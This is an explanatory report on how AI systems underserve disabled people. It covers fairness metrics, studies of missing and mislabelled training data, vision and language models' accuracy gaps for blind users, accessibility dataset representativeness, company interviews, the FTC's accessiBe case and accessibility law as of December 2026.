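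Suppose the grocery app uses a model to block fraudulent orders, based on how customers move through the checkout. It accepts 950 of 1,000 genuine orders from sighted customers and 32 of 40 from screen reader users. The true-positive rates are 95% and 80%, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.15. The model accepts 94% of all genuine orders, but that figure doesn't show that it rejects one in five from screen reader users. Equal opportunity doesn't account for fraudulent orders that get through, and the gap would also close if the model blocked more genuine orders from sighted customers.

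### Deleting a group from the training data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how this gap changes when a group becomes rarer in the training data. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income and credit, and two medical image datasets. They deleted none, 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training examples from each dataset. They left the test data unchanged, so it still included the group, and trained each model ten times.

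In a separate experiment, they kept the whole group but mislabeled 20% of its positive training examples as negative, for example by recording some high-earning women as low earners. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap in each case.

| What the model predicts | Disadvantaged group | All data | 80% of group deleted | Whole group deleted | 20% of positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
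| High income | Women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| High income | Unmarried or divorced people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| No reoffending | African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Low violent crime | Ethnicities other than white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment | Races other than white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Good credit | People aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
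| Chest disease | Women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin condition | People with very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Deleting 80% of a group from the data barely changed the gap. Deleting the whole group clearly widened it in only two of the eight comparisons, both involving women. This is probably because the same features predict the outcome in both groups. If education and age predict employment in much the same way for everyone, for example, a model can learn the pattern from white people alone. But the gap for violent crime was already large, at 0.33, with nobody deleted, so missing data can't have been its only cause.

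Wrong labels did more damage than missing records. Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as deleting every woman from the data. In the grocery app, staff who reviewed past orders might have marked genuine ones as fraud because the customer paused for a long time and pressed Tab a hundred times. If the company then collected more orders from screen reader users and labelled them the same way, the extra data would further train the model to reject genuine orders.

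Mislabelling was most harmful where other information in the data, which Ceccon and colleagues call a proxy, revealed who belonged to the group. A model with strong proxies can apply what it learns from the wrong labels to that group alone. Screen reader users would be easy to pick out at a checkout, since the blind and low-vision people in the A11y-CUA recordings never used the mouse, so the company couldn't protect them just by leaving disability out of its records.

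When a fifth of the positives were mislabelled, six of the eight comparisons showed a smaller gap with the whole group deleted than with it kept. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be better to leave a group out. Their results don't support a conclusion that strong, because in five of those six comparisons the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. In the sixth, which involved unmarried and divorced people, deletion narrowed the gap even when the labels were right. The results support the weaker conclusion that adding badly labelled examples is unlikely to help.

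The researchers urge developers not to use their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce data from disadvantaged groups to test models before using any of it for training. If the grocery company put all 40 orders from screen reader users into training, it would have none left to show that the model blocks a fifth of them.

### Why disability may be different

None of the groups in these experiments consisted of disabled people. The employment data record whether people have difficulty with sight, hearing or memory, but the models used this only as an input. Researchers could repeat the experiment on the same public data with disabled people as the group.

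Even that would test only data in tables, where everyone has the same columns. The medical images are also fairly uniform, since hospitals take chest X-rays in a standard way. Photos by blind people can differ from other photos in what they show and how clearly they show it.

A more important difference is that Ceccon and colleagues removed people from the data without removing any of the categories the model had to predict. With every woman gone, the model could still learn to identify high earners from the men. By contrast, a model trained on a collection without white canes has no examples from which to learn to name them. Nor does a model have examples of the truck icon if nobody collects the order page.

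### What CLIP missed in blind people's images

Researchers can test whether more data from disabled people makes models fairer with ORBIT, a collection of 3,822 videos that 67 blind and low-vision people filmed on their phones. The videos show 486 objects that belong to them, both alone and among other things. According to *ORBIT* (2021), one aim was to support recognisers that users can teach to identify their belongings from a few videos.

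In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. Given a photo and a list of names, CLIP picks the name that fits best. The team tested 25 versions because many other systems were built on CLIP. Accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on images from blind and low-vision people, taken from ORBIT and part of VizWiz, than on two collections of web images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

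The collections show different objects, so some of the 15 points may be due to the objects rather than to who took the images. Massiceti and colleagues therefore also looked for causes within the blind people's images and found three.

The largest difference was between everyday objects and objects that assist blind people. When CLIP had to choose between 20 names for an object filmed alone, it was right 58.9% of the time for everyday objects and 41.8% for assistive ones. The worst recognised included braille note-takers, talking book devices and liquid level indicators, which warn a blind person that a cup is nearly full. The team searched the captions in three large web collections used to train such models and found that assistive objects came up 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones, after adjusting for the number of search terms.

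Versions of CLIP trained on larger collections of web data were generally more accurate, but the accuracy gap between the two kinds of object stayed about the same. One collection had seven times as many mentions of objects as a smaller one but fewer than four times as many different objects, so much of the extra data repeated what was already there.

Image quality also affected accuracy. In ORBIT, poor lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points and blur by 11, other things being equal. In VizWiz, the drops were 8 points and 1 point. These faults usually reduced accuracy no more for assistive objects than for everyday ones.

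The third cause was the language used to describe objects. Blind people often describe things by touch, but CLIP was 7 points less accurate when an object's name included its material, as in "plastic cup", than when it included its colour. The captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

### How far five examples closed the gap

Massiceti and colleagues then gave CLIP five images of each object. They combined these images into a prototype of the object, as Chen and colleagues did for rare icons. They also tried giving CLIP descriptions of the objects written by GPT-4. The table shows results for the better of two ways of using the descriptions.

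| Help given to CLIP | Setting | Assistive objects | Everyday objects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Object alone | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 |
| Descriptions | Object alone | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 |
| Five images | Object alone | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 |
| None | Among other things | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| Descriptions | Among other things | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
| Five images | Among other things | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

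Five images nearly closed the gap for objects filmed alone. For objects filmed among others, as people usually come across them, five images left a gap of almost 15 points, and even 40 didn't close it. The table also shows that the gap alone is a poor guide. In the cluttered scenes, descriptions narrowed it almost as much as images did, but CLIP recognised only a third of the assistive objects with descriptions, compared with more than half with images.

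Each of the 486 objects counted as its own class, so the examples and the test showed the same person's cane. This suits an app that each user trains on their own objects, but it doesn't show that five photos of one cane would help a model recognise other people's canes.

The five images also worked much better in versions of CLIP trained on a lot of ordinary web data. The remaining gap was nine to ten times as large for versions trained on fewer than 100 million images as for those trained on more than a billion. General data apparently made a few well-chosen examples far more useful, though it didn't remove the gap.

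### Newer models

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, repeated the comparison with seven open multimodal models and 1,036 ORBIT clips. The models had to name each object without a list to choose from. They scored 52% to 70% on everyday objects and 21% to 44% on assistive ones, with a gap of at least 20 points for each model. One model called a liquid level indicator a measuring cup. The models were moderately sized, and the best models of late 2026 would probably recognise many more of these objects.

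The same team found that extra training data greatly improved one model's ability to read braille in images. Seven of the eight models they tested scored below 10 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their text matched the original. After the team trained one of the seven, Llama 3.2, on images of braille sentences, its score rose from about 8.5 to about 85. Most of the improvement came from the first 30,000 examples.

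Karamolegkou and colleagues generated the braille images by computer from ordinary English sentences, so no blind person had to contribute any. They could do this because they knew exactly what was missing and could produce it easily. The test images were also generated, though with flaws added to imitate blind people's photos, so the model might do worse on a real braille page.

Poor photo quality still reduced the accuracy of models in 2025, but it affected some much more than others. Garg and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 was 42 percentage points less accurate on flawed product photos than on clear ones, and Molmo, another open model, was 51 points less accurate. Both drops were roughly twice as large as GPT-4.1's. Among 55 photos whose only flaw was rotation, GPT-4.1 identified 49 products and Molmo identified 19. Developers could probably reduce errors on rotated photos by training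 models on rotated copies of photos they already have.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530 videos by visually impaired people from sites such as YouTube and Bilibili for *VIABench*. They wanted to test whether models could guide someone step by step to a goal, but found few videos of this. Annotators who had studied the real videos filmed 231 more, imitating how visually impaired people move and hold a camera. Simulated videos can fill a gap in a test, but they include only the behaviour that the annotators noticed.

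The models performed worst when they had to warn of a hazard without being asked. The test has no matching videos by sighted people, so it can't show how much of the poor performance comes from the way blind people film.

### Who contributes to accessibility datasets

A dataset from disabled people may still leave many of them out. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 190 datasets from disabled people and older adults, dating from 1984 to 2021. Only 47% reported contributors' ages, 54% their gender and 5% their race. More than a third reported nothing about age, gender, race or education, so nobody can tell from the documentation whether those datasets are balanced.

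In datasets that reported gender, men and boys made up 60% of contributors on average. The imbalance was larger in autism datasets, where only a third of contributors were women and girls, perhaps partly because doctors often miss autism in women. Vision datasets were evenly balanced. About half of the datasets that reported age included someone aged 65 or over, but older people were scarce in autism and learning disability datasets. The average age in vision datasets was about 49, although sight loss becomes more common with age.

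These figures don't necessarily describe the data in commercial products, because Kamikubo and colleagues could review only datasets with public documentation. Companies themselves may not know who is in their data. One data scientist interviewed for *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) excluded unintelligible speech recordings that a coworker thought probably came from people with speech disabilities.

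Disabled people are also hard to count. In *Disability data futures* (2024), Bonnielin Swenor writes that common measures miss many people with long COVID, other chronic conditions or psychiatric disabilities. A company that used such measures to check its data could conclude that the data included enough disabled people even if whole groups were missing.

### Why averages fail small, varied groups

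Adding examples can make a model more confident in a mistake. Kamikubo and colleagues describe a simulation by Treviranus in which models for self-driving vehicles would run over someone who pushed a wheelchair backwards. After Treviranus added examples of people using wheelchairs, the models still failed, but with higher confidence. Treviranus suspected that moving backwards was still an outlier. If nearly all the new examples show wheelchairs rolling forwards, training on them could make a model more confident that the next wheelchair will too.

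An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose the grocery company adds thousands of correctly labelled orders from screen reader users, nearly all of whom use a keyboard. In the next test, the model accepts all 36 genuine orders from keyboard users but blocks all four from people who combine a screen reader with voice control. The group's acceptance rate for genuine orders rises from 80% to 90%, and the equal opportunity gap shrinks from 15 points to 5, even though none of the four voice control users can buy food.

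Reporting the four separately would reveal the problem but not measure it well, because a single order would change their rate by 25 points. The company could learn more by asking them to try the checkout and watching what goes wrong.

Advice from language models also covers some disabilities better than others. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible. Depending on the model, answers mentioned an average of 44% to 64% of nine disability categories. Models often mentioned vision, hearing and mobility, but few mentioned speech in more than 30% of their answers. Someone with a speech impairment would often find nothing about their needs, although an answer can be good without mentioning every disability.

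### Asking the same question with a disability named

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested whether answers get worse when a question mentions a disability. It paired each of 234 neutral questions with nine versions, each mentioning a different category of disability. For example, one neutral question asks how parents can support children's education at home, and its counterpart asks the same about children with vision impairments. A language model scored 21 models' answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

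The answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49% for GPT-4o, and between 23% and 57% across all the models. The rate was highest for questions about speech impairments, at 48%. Some answers suggested captions and sign language interpreters for blind people, or a screen reader for deaf people. One recommended a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions.

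These percentages probably exaggerate the effect. On a ten-point scale, a one-point drop is always more than 5%, so random variation in the scores would produce many drops even if the answers were equally good on average. The main results don't include how often the disability version scored higher, and that count would help show how much of the effect is noise. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the team compared average scores on the questions about vision and found a drop too large to be due to chance.

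The two questions in a pair also differ in difficulty. To answer the one about children with vision impairments, a model needs to know about braille and screen readers as well as homework. A lower score may therefore mean that the model knows less about disability, not that it treats disabled people with less care. Tone worsened in at least half of the pairs for every model, but this may not show unfair treatment either. The team measured tone partly with a program that scores words as positive or negative, and an accurate answer about disability may need more negative-sounding words, such as "difficulty" or "pain".

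Panda and colleagues recommend adding examples about disability to the training data but did not test this. In a preliminary experiment, they got better answers without new training data by changing the prompt to draw attention to disability. The models apparently already had some of the knowledge they needed.

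## Interviews and legal cases: how data gaps reach products and who answers for them

Companies sometimes release a product even though employees know it leaves disabled people out. Interviews with staff suggest that deadlines, budgets and unclear responsibility explain much of this. Disabled users get only partial help from the law, which mostly regulates what companies advertise and whether their own websites and apps work.

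### Twenty-five people at one company

*Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* is based on interviews with 25 people who had worked on generative AI products at a large technology company. The paper does not name the company, but all six researchers worked there and five list Google as their affiliation. The interviewees included data scientists, product managers, safety analysts and user researchers. Twelve had worked on accessibility, and seven said they were disabled.

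The researchers chose the interviewees from 81 people who had answered emails to staff discussion groups, some of which were about accessibility. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so an average team may know less about it than these interviews suggest. The researchers also usually spoke to only one member of a team, so they couldn't compare colleagues' accounts.

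One manager described a voice product that had no captions, although the company's rules required them. The team panicked when it found out. The manager said this happened because nobody had the job of reminding people. On a new AI product, the same manager did that job unofficially for six months, adding accessibility to the requirements and borrowing testers from another team, until the company created a role for it.

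Attempts to involve disabled people often came too late or reached too few of them. One researcher wanted to study how employees who use assistive technology get IT support. The approval process, which was meant to protect participants, took so long that the team moved on and the study never happened. A manager's team aimed for 10% of participants to have a disability of any kind, or two people in a study of 20. If one in ten of those disabled participants used a screen reader, about four out of five such studies would include no screen reader users.

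The company also had two separate reviews before launch. Its accessibility guidelines covered familiar faults such as missing captions, while its responsible AI review covered harms such as stereotypes in a model's output. Interviewees said the second review concentrated on gender and race. One safety analyst admitted that, for some launches, reviewers had not told teams to make sure the product worked with a screen reader. If a model gave a button the wrong label, the error could get past both reviews because the button would have a label and the label wouldn't be offensive.

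The two sets of rules could also conflict. One team was preparing a tool to answer blind people's questions about images, with a safety filter that blocked sexual content. The filter prevented blind users from getting descriptions of sexual images that sighted users could see. The analyst who reviewed the tool thought the company should make an exception to its safety policy.

Staff sometimes agreed that something was wrong but not on who should fix it. A manager of a software product compared one accessibility fault to a "hot potato" that her team and a hardware team passed back and forth. Labels from a model could cause the same argument. If a phone labels the grocery app's truck icon "shipping rates", the shop that left out the name, the team that built the screen reader or the team that trained the model could be at fault.

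### Known faults and silent users

A research engineer at the company found that a very early version of a language model mentioned people with cerebral palsy and wheelchair users too often when it portrayed disabled people. He traced the problem to specific training data but never tried to fix it, because changing the data was complicated. Counting the examples about disability would not have revealed the problem, because the data had plenty of them.

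A company may never learn of other faults. A data scientist expected that people with speech disabilities would be unable to use a product that required spoken conversation, or to send feedback through it. This was a prediction, and the study has no data on how many people were affected. The same thing could easily happen in the grocery app if "Report a problem" were behind an unnamed icon. The shop would hear about late deliveries and bruised fruit but not about the icon, and might assume that the icon works.

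Companies can avoid this by accepting reports outside the product, for example by phone or email. The company in the study also had a group for disabled employees that collected feedback from its members and took it to senior managers. This feedback helps, although employees of a technology company probably have more technical skill than most customers.

### Letting communities set terms for their data

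Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cripping AI* that disabled people often supply training data or comment on a finished system but have little influence over how developers collect, interpret and use the data. Some disabled people have helped write annotation guidelines, but a community may also want to decide who can use its data afterwards.

In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organizations that represent people with vision impairments or dwarfism. Each organization was preparing 400 annotated photos of its community to improve how AI image generators portray disabled people. The researchers interviewed the three project leads about how their organizations made decisions, taught them about copyright and data licences in a 90-minute webinar, and then helped each one write a licence.

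All three leads chose one standard licence, CC BY-SA, over another that allows any use of the data. CC BY-SA requires users to credit the source and to share anything they make from the data on the same terms. The leads then added their own conditions on who could use the photos and for what.

A Kenyan organization for people with visual impairments allowed research and AI training but banned changes to the photos. Many of its members are children, and people had previously turned photos of disabled people into jokes online. A second organization allowed a wide range of uses but banned facial recognition, policing and attempts to identify the people shown. A third, which represents people with dwarfism, banned use by the media, for-profit companies, and the entertainment and drug industries. It had long refused to let drug companies use its materials to market treatments, and its licence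 included the sentence "we do not wish to be altered or changed".

These terms protect people but could also limit how much the photos improve image generators. For-profit companies make many of the most widely used generators, so the third organization's ban could keep its photos out of the products it hopes to improve. The Kenyan organization's ban on changes might deter developers who need to crop or resize photos before training. Some of the added terms also contradict the basic licence, which allows adaptation and commercial use, so a developer might not know which to follow.

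The leads worried more about enforcement. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them. Choksi and colleagues agree that a licence can't prevent misuse by itself, and they suggest that the websites that host datasets should record who downloads them and handle complaints. The study did not track what happened to the photos, and it recorded the choices of three project leads, whose members might have chosen differently.

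Recordings of screen reader use would raise harder privacy questions than photos, because a screen can show messages, prescriptions and bank balances. Developers can leave such screens out, as Apple did, but models then have less training data for them. As a compromise, developers could pay disabled people to use realistic pharmacy and banking apps with invented accounts. The recordings would show how people use such apps without revealing their health or financial information, though people may be less careful with invented money than with their own.

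### What accessiBe promised

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, accused accessiBe of exaggerating what its AI could do. The company sold accessWidget, a type of plug-in called an overlay, which changes how a website behaves during a visit without permanently changing the site's code. The usual plan cost $490 a year.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe claimed that one line of code would make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for web accessibility. A settings panel for options such as text size and contrast would immediately meet 30% of the requirements. Within 48 hours, the AI would meet the other 70%, which included adjusting menus, forms and buttons for screen readers and writing accurate descriptions of images. It would then check the site again every 24 hours.

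The FTC alleged that many websites with the plug-in still had serious faults:

| What was on the website | What a screen reader user got |
|---|---|
| Photo of a steak | "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" |
| Chicken with asparagus on a white plate | "Cooked food on green ceramic plate" |
| Five-star rating | "Previous" button |
| Down payment of 20% in a mortgage calculator | "Text" |
| Menu page showing appetizers | Dessert tab announced as selected |
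| Item added to a shopping cart | No announcement |
| Calendar in a reservation form | Keyboard stuck on one month |

Several of these elements had names, so counting missing names would not have flagged them. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every website they checked by hand.

The complaint is weaker evidence of how well the plug-in worked overall. A website fails WCAG if it breaks one relevant requirement at the level most laws use, so a site can fail and still be fairly easy to use. The FTC did not report how many sites it tested or compare them with and without the plug-in. Its examples were enough to challenge a promise that the plug-in would work on any website, but they can't show whether the plug-in made the average site better or worse.

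The FTC also accused accessiBe of paying for reviews that looked independent. The company paid $1,900 for a review on a web design site, and the review did not mention the payment at first. Such reviews could mislead a shop owner who has never used a screen reader and so can't tell whether the plug-in works.

### What the order changed

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against accessiBe became final in April 2025. The company agreed to pay $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations. It may no longer claim that its products make any website meet WCAG, or keep it that way, unless it has reliable evidence from tests by qualified people. It must also tell buyers, before they pay, that the plug-in won't fix pages hosted by other companies unless those companies use it too. The order lasts at least 20 years. When the FTC announced the settlement, it put the maximum penalty at $51,744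 per violation.

The FTC can use the million dollars to refund people who bought the plug-in. The order gives no compensation to disabled people who couldn't use the websites, because they weren't accessiBe's customers. AccessiBe claimed 167,743 customers on its home page, so an equal split would give each about $6. In letters to people who had commented on the settlement, the FTC (2025) declined a request for a larger payment, saying that the order as a whole gave comprehensive relief.

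Blind people had complained long before the FTC acted. The National Federation of the Blind's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission Regarding the accessiBe Consent Order* (2025) dates the organization's first public objection to July 2021, three and a half years before the FTC's complaint. Such an organization lets people report faults without using the faulty website, but it can't make a company respond.

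The case was about advertising, so it left some questions about accessibility unanswered. Many shops take payments through another company's website, and a blind customer who can't use that site can't buy anything. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the action but took no position on whether the law makes a website's owner responsible for payment pages run by another company. A company could also sell a very similar plug-in without breaking the FTC's rules if it said that the plug-in fixed only some faults.

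### Whether automatic repair lets developers off

Critics of automatic repair argue that it gives developers a reason not to fix their own products. Accessible Web, an accessibility company, told the FTC that a website owner who buys an ineffective tool in good faith may put off getting a better one. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible, since an owner who believes a plug-in has solved the problem has little reason to pay for anything else.

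Repair tools can also move work from developers to disabled people, a risk that Tang and colleagues urge researchers to examine. The grocery app's developer could type "Track order" once, in perhaps a minute, and every customer would hear the right name. If a repair tool on each customer's phone predicts the name instead, each customer has to check it. If a thousand customers each take a minute to check the truck icon, they lose almost 17 hours in total.

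The reply is that people need to use the apps that exist now. Someone who needs groceries tonight can't wait for the next update. Apple built Screen Recognition partly because some apps have been abandoned and will never be updated. Developers were already leaving out names before phones could guess them, so removing the guesses would not make developers supply the names.

The criticism is more convincing when the website's owner installs the tool than when the user does. An owner may buy an overlay instead of fixing the site, and may point to it when someone complains. Screen Recognition runs on the customer's phone, and the developer may not know about it. It could still do some harm if developers came to rely on phones to fill in names. Researchers could check whether developers add fewer names to the same apps after a phone gains such a feature. Until someone measures this, the possible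 harm is a weak reason to withhold a tool that helps people now.

Companies could also use the guesses to prompt repairs. When a phone guesses the name of a button, it could report the missing name to the developer, with the user's permission and without a picture of the screen. The developer could then supply the right name for everyone.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The law places most duties on the organization that offers a website, app or device, and the dates have changed more than once.

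| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Companies that sell certain products and services to consumers, including phones, banking and online shopping | Make them accessible | 28 June 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Companies that develop AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Use sufficiently representative data and make the system accessible | Originally 2 August 2026, with a delay proposed |
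| US rule on public bodies | State and local governments serving 50,000 people or more | Meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA | 26 April 2027 |
| US rule on public bodies | Smaller governments and special districts | Meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA | 26 April 2028 |

The European Accessibility Act applies to online shops, so a grocery app in the EU should give its truck icon a usable name. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a turnover of no more than 2 million euros are exempt. Larger companies can avoid a requirement by showing that it would be a disproportionate burden. Each EU country enforces the rules itself.

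The EU AI Act deals more directly with training data. It requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, but it doesn't set a minimum number of disabled people to include. The requirement to limit errors may matter as much as the requirement for representative data, since wrong labels did more damage than missing records in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. The Act also lets developers use sensitive personal data, including health data, to find and correct bias if they have no other way to do so and follow strict safeguards. This partly addresses the conflict between privacy and the need for data.

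But the rules on data cover only high-risk systems, and the list of those systems does not include tools that name icons. Even a model that blocked genuine orders from screen reader users as fraud would probably not be covered, because the entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Companies should check the amended text before relying on the original date.

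Four days before the first deadline, the US Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave public bodies another year to comply with its accessibility rule. The rule covers websites and apps that a public body runs itself or provides through a contractor, so a city can't avoid it by buying a parking app from another company.

In 2024 the department defended the original dates partly because more technology was available to make websites and apps accessible, but in 2026 it decided it had overestimated what public bodies could do with their staff and technology. It cited a congressman who had written that generative AI could not reliably repair science and mathematics materials at scale without human oversight. The department gave no test results to support this, and models have improved quickly since. Still, a fluent but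 wrong description of an equation could mislead a blind student, so someone would need to check the results.

Disability groups opposed the delay. One argued that the rule had already taken 14 years and was a compromise between disabled people's needs and public bodies' resources. The Justice Department replied that the time spent writing the rule did not affect whether public bodies could meet the deadlines. It also worried that people would sue public bodies that missed the deadlines. The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*, notes that the department changed only the dates but plans to review the requirements further. The dates could therefore move again.

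The Title II web accessibility rule does not cover private businesses. The general ban on disability discrimination applies to many of them, but they have no equivalent technical standard. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) mentions a rule for businesses only as a future possibility, although the Department of Justice first asked for comments on one in 2010.

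### When a phone guesses wrong about another company's button

Suppose the grocery app has an unnamed icon that cancels an order, and a customer's phone labels it "close". The customer double-taps it to leave the page and loses the order. In the EU, the shop may have broken the law by not naming the icon. The phone's maker must make the phone itself accessible, but neither EU law sets a standard for how often the phone must label another company's buttons correctly.

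In the United States, the rule on public bodies wouldn't apply to either company. The FTC could act if the phone's maker had advertised its guesses as reliable. Apple and Google warn that their guesses may be wrong. These warnings help customers but make a case like the one against accessiBe much harder to bring.

The customer may not know which company to complain to. The name "Close" sounds the same whether the shop's developer typed it or the phone generated it, unless the phone marks generated names, and VoiceOver users can turn that warning off. A screen reader could keep a private list of the names it has generated, so that a customer who loses an order can find out where the wrong name came from.
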